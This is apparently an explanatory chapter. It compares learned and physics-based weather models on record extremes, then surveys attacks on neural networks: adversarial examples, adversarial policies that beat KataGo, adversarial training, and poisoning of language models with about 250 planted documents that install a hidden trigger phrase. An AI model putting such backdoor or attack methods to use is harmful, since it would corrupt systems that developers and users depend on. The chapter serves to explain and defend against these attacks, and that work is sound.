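GraphCast trained on squared error, which affects how it forecasts rare events. Suppose that the weather today leaves a 10% chance of 45 °C in three days' time and a 90% chance of 38 °C, and that the local record is 42 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average:

0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 38 = 38.7

A forecast of 38.7 has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 6.3² + 0.9 × 0.7² = 4.41, compared with 4.9 for a forecast of 38 and 44.1 for 45. A network trained on squared error could therefore learn the exact chance of a record and still never forecast one. Some learned models train on absolute error instead, which favours the median, here 38.

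Statisticians call 38.7 the conditional mean, the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that even a perfect forecast of this average will look too mild if researchers score it only on days that turned out extreme. In the example, the forecast is 6.3 degrees too low every time the record is broken. Scoring only more extreme days never narrows this gap. So errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken do not prove that a model has a ceiling.

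Averaging also explains why the learned models forecast too few records. HRES follows one possible course of the weather, so in the example it would reach 45 about one time in ten.

But averaging does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the record days. If HRES picked at random between the two outcomes with the right probabilities, it would forecast 38 on nine in ten of the days that reached 45. Its root-mean-square error on those days (the square root of the average squared error) would be 6.6 degrees, slightly worse than the 6.3 from forecasting the average. A single run can beat the average on those days only if it has better information, forecasts extremes too often, or is compared against a more favourable standard.

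### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers judge forecasts against an estimate of it. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues judged the learned models against ERA5, and they judged HRES against the estimate from which it starts its forecasts. This common practice is meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two data sets.

Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a coarser grid and judged every model against both. These are the root-mean-square errors two days ahead, on the records that ERA5 showed in 2020:

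| Type of record | Judged against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | HRES starting states | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES starting states | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES starting states | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

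HRES has a smaller error than GraphCast on heat records (0.87 versus 1.42) when each model is judged against its own data, but a larger one (2.27 versus 1.42) when both are judged against ERA5. The ranking for cold records reverses in the same way. On wind records, HRES has the smallest error with either data set as the standard.

Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against a common standard, the HRES starting states, and HRES still performed best. GraphCast did worse than HRES even though its final training had included data from 2020. However, the starting states come from the same physics model as the HRES forecasts, so the two may share errors.

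### Scoring the chance of a record

A fairer comparison would measure how much each forecast reveals about the chance of a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to do this. The method first turns each single forecast into probabilities, using what happened after similar forecasts at the same place. For example, if one in ten forecasts of 38.7 °C was followed by 45 °C, that forecast becomes a 10% chance of 45 °C. The method assumes only that a higher forecast never makes high temperatures less likely.

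They then score the probabilities above a threshold t, such as the old record:

score = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − H(z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower. H(z) is 1 if the actual temperature was z or lower, and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0. With a threshold of 42, three forecasts for the earlier example score as follows:

| Forecast | Score if it reaches 38 | Score if it reaches 45 | Average score |
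|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 45, 90% chance of 38 | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
| 38.7 for certain | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 45 for certain | 3 | 0 | 2.70 |

The honest probabilities have the best average, but someone who looked only at days that reached 45 would choose the last forecast, which gives a false alarm nine times out of ten.

Biegert and colleagues applied the score to the forecasts for 2020, using ERA5 as the standard for all models. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, air pressure and rain at every range they tested, from one to ten days. Its raw forecasts evidently contained information about the records, even though the values they predicted were too mild.

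The score measures only potential skill, because the method fits its probabilities to the same year that it scores. When the researchers fitted the probabilities for HRES and Pangu-Weather to 2018 and 2019 instead, the ranking mostly held for moderate extremes, but the gap between potential and actual scores tended to widen for rarer events. They also report a parallel study of records in 2022, in which all the models started from the same data and were judged against the same standard. In that study, HRES did best at short range even under the new score, but no longer consistently beat the learned models at longer range.

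Another way to get probabilities is to produce an ensemble by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with GraphCast, FuXi and a third model, making 50 forecasts each time. The ensembles narrowed the gap to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble but did not close it. A learned model trained probabilistically from the start did better, probably because varying the starting state does not remove a model's tendency to average.

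### Models trained to forecast probabilities

Some learned models produce dozens of possible forecasts instead of one average forecast. In the example, about one in ten of these should show 45 °C. Two papers from October 2026 tested such models on the records set in 2022.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google models with ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based runs. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

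Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction, fitted to earlier years, cut the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%. But it improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, so the learned models still scored better on that measure.

The results also depended on which dataset the forecasts were scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the HRES starting states contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The results above use the HRES starting states, but against ERA5 the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. On these, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better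 than the physics ensemble three days ahead, and WeatherGen was 7% better. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles.

The other paper, by Van Velthoven and colleagues, tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, so the two papers are not fully independent. It used the threshold score, mainly judging forecasts against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics ensemble by 18% to 34% on heat records and by 34% to 41% on cold records. At ten days, the lead on heat records fell to 2% to 10%. On wind records at two days, three of the four were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

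They then raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on how much each place's monthly extremes usually vary from year to year. For heat, the learned models' advantage grew as the threshold rose, reaching 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond the record, whereas it should have shrunk if the models had a ceiling.

That result is weaker than it looks, because only 28 observed cases of heat went that far beyond the record. The physics ensemble forecast such cases about eight times too often, and much of the learned models' advantage came from avoiding these false alarms. Even when the threshold was the old record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from cases in which no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it does not show that a model can forecast an unprecedented heatwave. The evidence is better for cold, where WeatherNext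 2 had about half the physics ensemble's error on the deepest records that occurred.

Both groups qualify their results. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since made its ensemble more detailed. They found that learned models do not currently forecast record heat worse than the physics ensemble, but they do not rule out a limit on how far those models can extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that a new local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data.

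### Removing the precedents

Some of the physics models' advantage remains unexplained. Averaging should matter least in forecasts a day or two ahead, when few outcomes are still possible, but HRES had its biggest lead at that range in the first study and did best there in the parallel study of 2022. Its errors on wind records also stayed lower when the forecasts were judged against a different standard. In their November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues still judge physics-based models better on records and on the peak strength of storms. But they left out work that had not yet passed peer review, and nearly all the studies of records they found used models that make a single forecast.

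In December 2022, a cold front crossed the United States, and the temperature in one place fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models forecast the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models in daily use, but they did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. The two approaches can be combined. For the 2023 floods in northern China, a detailed physics model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at the edges of its region. When another physics model supplied those conditions, the forecasts were useful only three days ahead.

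None of this settles whether a network can forecast an event with no precedent anywhere in its training data. Testing that requires removing the precedents, as in the FourCastNet experiment. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a similar test of StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. The researchers removed the 96 most extreme storms from its training data, including Hurricane Harvey, and it still produced storms more extreme than any left in the data. But they had given it each storm's first rainfall and told it to generate an extreme kind of storm. The test therefore showed that a network can produce unprecedented values, but didn't show whether it can predict when they are likely.

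A more decisive experiment would train one copy of a probabilistic weather model without severe heatwaves from anywhere in the world, a second without those from one region, and a third without the same number of ordinary days. Researchers would compare all three with a physics ensemble on the missing heatwaves, using station readings as the standard. If only the first copy failed, the model would depend on having similar heatwaves in its training data. If the first copy still gave the missing heatwaves realistic probabilities, it would have learned something that holds beyond its training examples, as the physical equations do. The same experiment with wind and rain would matter even more, since the evidence for learned models is weaker there.

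## Deliberate attacks on inputs and training data

An attacker searches for inputs that make a network give a wrong answer, whereas a heatwave exposes a forecasting model's weak points only by chance. In the flying network, a random error in one of the cat's four inputs did harm one time in four, while an error chosen by an attacker did harm every time. The difference is much larger in networks with thousands of inputs.

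### Changes too small to see

Soon after image networks became accurate, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested AlexNet in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that it classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would produce a particular wrong answer. People could hardly see the changes, but AlexNet classified a series of different altered pictures as ostriches. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

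The same group compared chosen changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits, where pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 left the digits easy to read but reduced accuracy to zero.

The changes also worked on networks they were not designed for. One network misclassified 20% of the digits altered to fool another small network, but made no errors on digits with larger random noise. Some altered digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on one network and use it against another without access to the second network's weights.

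### Many small pushes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this weakness comes from simple addition. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its weight. An attacker can change each input by a small amount e, raising it if its weight is positive and lowering it if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the total upwards, by e times the size of that weight. If m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, the total rises by:

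e × n × m

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because about half raise the total and half lower it. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical effect is only e × √n × m.

The table below assumes that every weight has a size of 0.01 and that each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record.

| Picture | Inputs (n) | Effect of chosen changes | Typical effect of random changes | Ratio (√n) |
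|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.031 | 0.0011 | 28 |
| Small photograph, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.0022 | 55 |
| Standard photograph, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 | 388 |

A network with more inputs may have smaller weights, but that would shrink both effects by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. In the largest picture, random noise would have to move each pixel value by about one and a half times the full range from black to white to have the same effect as the chosen changes.

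The same arithmetic explains the conspiracy effect that Hinton and colleagues described, but here an attacker makes the tiny changes to the inputs instead of the weights.

A real network has many layers, so no single list of weights shows which way to push each pixel. Backpropagation, which is used in training to calculate how each weight affects the error, can be carried one step further back to calculate how each pixel affects it. The attacker then moves every pixel by e in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that normally misclassified about 1% of handwritten digits. With e set to a quarter of the range from black to white, people could still read the digits, but the network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

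The square-root relation also holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) showed this in theory, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found that the relation predicted how much random noise deep image networks could tolerate.

But deep networks don't behave like one large sum, even for small changes to a single picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's output as a picture changed gradually, and found that the output bent more often in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The adding up of many small effects explains how invisible changes can have a large effect, but not what the network detects in those changes or why networks trained on different pictures share the same weaknesses.

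### Real patterns that people miss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the attacks alter patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so a faint texture can be as useful to it as ears or a tail. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the right label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. They claim that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust.

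To test this, they built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and chose a new category for each picture. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in the new category, then changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with their correct labels.

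The new network classified 63.3% of the normal test pictures correctly when the new categories were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network with ordinary training. If the changes had been meaningless glitches, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In a harder version, every picture from one category received the same wrong label, so the visible animal consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%.

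This also helps explain why attacks carry over between networks, because networks that learn from similar pictures are likely to find the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs, and those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for another network.

These patterns differ from shortcuts such as the sand behind a camel, which stop working when the background changes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that they remain useful on natural pictures the network has never seen. They fail only when someone tampers with the picture. A network that relies on them has made no mistake by the standard it was trained on.

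The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made some without useful patterns, and a network trained on those examples did not learn to classify normal pictures.

### Attacks through overlapping concepts

Recent research links attacks to superposition, in which a network represents concepts with overlapping patterns of activation because it has fewer units than concepts. Suppose "canary" raises a unit's activation and "copper" lowers it, while "Tuesday" has its own unit. An input with 0.6 of "canary" and 0.5 of "Tuesday" correctly produces the answer "canary". If an attacker adds 0.2 of "copper", the first unit falls to 0.4 and the answer changes to "Tuesday", even though the input still contains more "canary" than anything else and the attacker added no "Tuesday".

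*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small networks where every overlap could be measured. It compared the best attack calculated from the overlaps alone with the attacks that a standard search found. Their similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When a network had enough units to keep every category separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

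The overlaps also determined whether attacks worked on other networks. Only 5% did when the training data allowed networks to arrange their categories differently, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. Attacks that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten categories shared two units and 0.16 when they shared ten. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but the researchers do not claim that all attacks depend on it.

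Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. Their evidence from a full-sized image network is indirect, because nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition in such a network.

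Cammarata, and separately Shone and Dunlap, found few neurons that mix unrelated concepts, which counts against superposition as a general explanation. But a network whose hidden neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts can still have overlaps at its output. ResNet-18, for example, chooses among 1,000 categories using only 512 numbers, so its categories cannot all be independent.

### Training against attacks

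The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answer for each altered example. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within a set limit:

average over examples of max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)

Here x is the input, y is its correct label and δ is any change within the limit.

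In the digit experiment, adversarial training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%, because random changes, unlike an attacker's, almost never line up with the weights. But Goodfellow and colleagues had trained and tested their network with a quick, single-step attack. Other researchers soon made stronger attacks by taking many small steps. *Position* (2025) describes the cycle that followed, in which each defence worked against one attack and then failed against another.

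Researchers now use a standard set of four strong attacks to compare defences. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected results for 186 defended networks published between 2018 and 2024 and compared them with undefended networks of the same or similar design. These are the averages on three tests, where the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps for the CIFAR tests and 4 for ImageNet:

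| Test | Defended networks | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the collection classified 75.3% of pictures correctly under attack, whereas an undefended network usually gets almost none right. But on normal pictures, its accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network, so it made about 13 times as many errors.

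Ilyas and colleagues' account helps explain this loss of accuracy. Suppose a faint texture identifies the animal in 95% of photographs and its shape does so in 90%, and an attacker can reverse the texture but not the shape. A network that relies on texture scores 95% normally and 0% under attack, while one that relies on shape scores 90% in both cases. The defence works by making the network ignore useful evidence, which lowers overall accuracy if attacks are rare and raises it if they are common.

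Larger networks and more data also help. Zimmerli and colleagues cite experiments on tailored attacks that combined adversarial training with larger networks and large amounts of artificial data. Robustness on CIFAR-10 kept improving, although low-quality data limited the gains. The researchers who ran these experiments expected accuracy under attack to level off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures also fool people. Zimmerli and colleagues measured benefits from size and well-chosen data themselves, but their results are weak evidence about the attacks in the table because they did not tailor their alterations to any particular model.

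A defence can also move the weakness elsewhere. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut successful attacks on the network's main weak point by 96%, but most of the successful attacks by a newly trained attacker then exploited a different weak point.

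### A Go champion that loses to a weak player

Two features of Go could make a robust system easier to build. The attacker can only make legal moves, and a program that learns by playing against itself has faced an opponent in every game. KataGo, a free program trained this way, is far stronger than any human player. It uses a neural network to judge positions and a search program to look ahead.

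Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the weights. It first learned to trick a version of KataGo that played without search into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the attacker then passed while it was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of these games.

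The researchers fixed this by adding a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it had already secured. The protected version could no longer lose in this way, and it won about 46% of games against the unprotected one, so the rule weakened it only slightly.

They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which KataGo apparently did not detect as a threat in time. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the attacker played so badly in general that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned its strategy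 and used it to beat several leading Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting some of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. Versions trained this way defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

The ring attack still worked on KataGo after more than a year of this extra practice. A retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily. Another attacker learned a new trick that made the December 2023 version give away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched moderately, and fewer when KataGo searched more.

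Tseng and colleagues also alternately trained an attacker and KataGo for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at moderate search. The new attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, so the defence made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

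The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution made it hard to follow a ring across the board. The new program played at a professional level but lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attacker, so convolution was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges.

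Their results are also somewhat encouraging, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding it. In the nine-round experiment, the search for attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the defence. If researchers could find varied attacks with less computing power, they might be able to train against enough of them.

### Planted documents

An attacker can also plant false examples in the training data before training is finished. Language models are exposed to this because they learn from public web pages, which anyone can write. Nobody has to check each example in a large dataset, which makes such data attractive but also makes tampering possible.

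*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a hidden fault to every language model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. A hundred documents were not enough. The poisoned models wrote normally until a particular phrase appeared, and then produced nonsense. For the largest model, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would protect larger models because they train on more text.

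The number of planted documents may matter more than their share of the training data because if the trigger phrase occurs only in those documents, adding ordinary text provides little evidence against what they teach. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal the fault, because they don't contain the phrase.

The largest model in the experiments was much smaller than today's leading ones, and making a model write nonsense may be easier than giving it a more complicated hidden behaviour. But a separate test in which the phrase made a model switch from English to German followed the same pattern, so the result is not specific to nonsense output.

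### Finding the fault and fixing it

Attackers can exploit hand-written systems too, and readable rules make weaknesses easier to find. But the rules also let the owner see exactly what is wrong. For example, adding "weka" to line 2 of the flight rules corrects the answer for that bird without changing the answer for any other.

KataGo contains both kinds of knowledge, so it allows a closer comparison. One written rule completely fixed the passing weakness, whereas more than a year of training on practice positions only made the ring weakness harder to exploit. This is partly because passing is a single action that a rule can forbid, while judging whether stones are safe affects play throughout the game. A player can explain the ring trap to a beginner in a few sentences, but nobody can add those sentences to KataGo's weights. A programmer could write a separate check for endangered rings,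 but it would have to recognise many shapes without spoiling good moves elsewhere.

A rule book also becomes harder to repair as it grows, because a new rule may conflict with old ones, as MYCIN's advice on drugs showed. Even then, people can inspect the rules involved and trace how they led to a wrong answer.

The difference is greatest for planted knowledge. If someone had slipped a false statement into Cyc, its staff could have deleted it once they found it, along with any stored conclusions the program had drawn from it. Deleting a planted document from a language model's training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. The developer can train a new model, at great expense, or continue training the old one on clean text. When Souly and colleagues continued training models with the language-switching fault on clean text, the fault weakened slowly, and at different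 rates depending on how the planted text had been mixed into the data.
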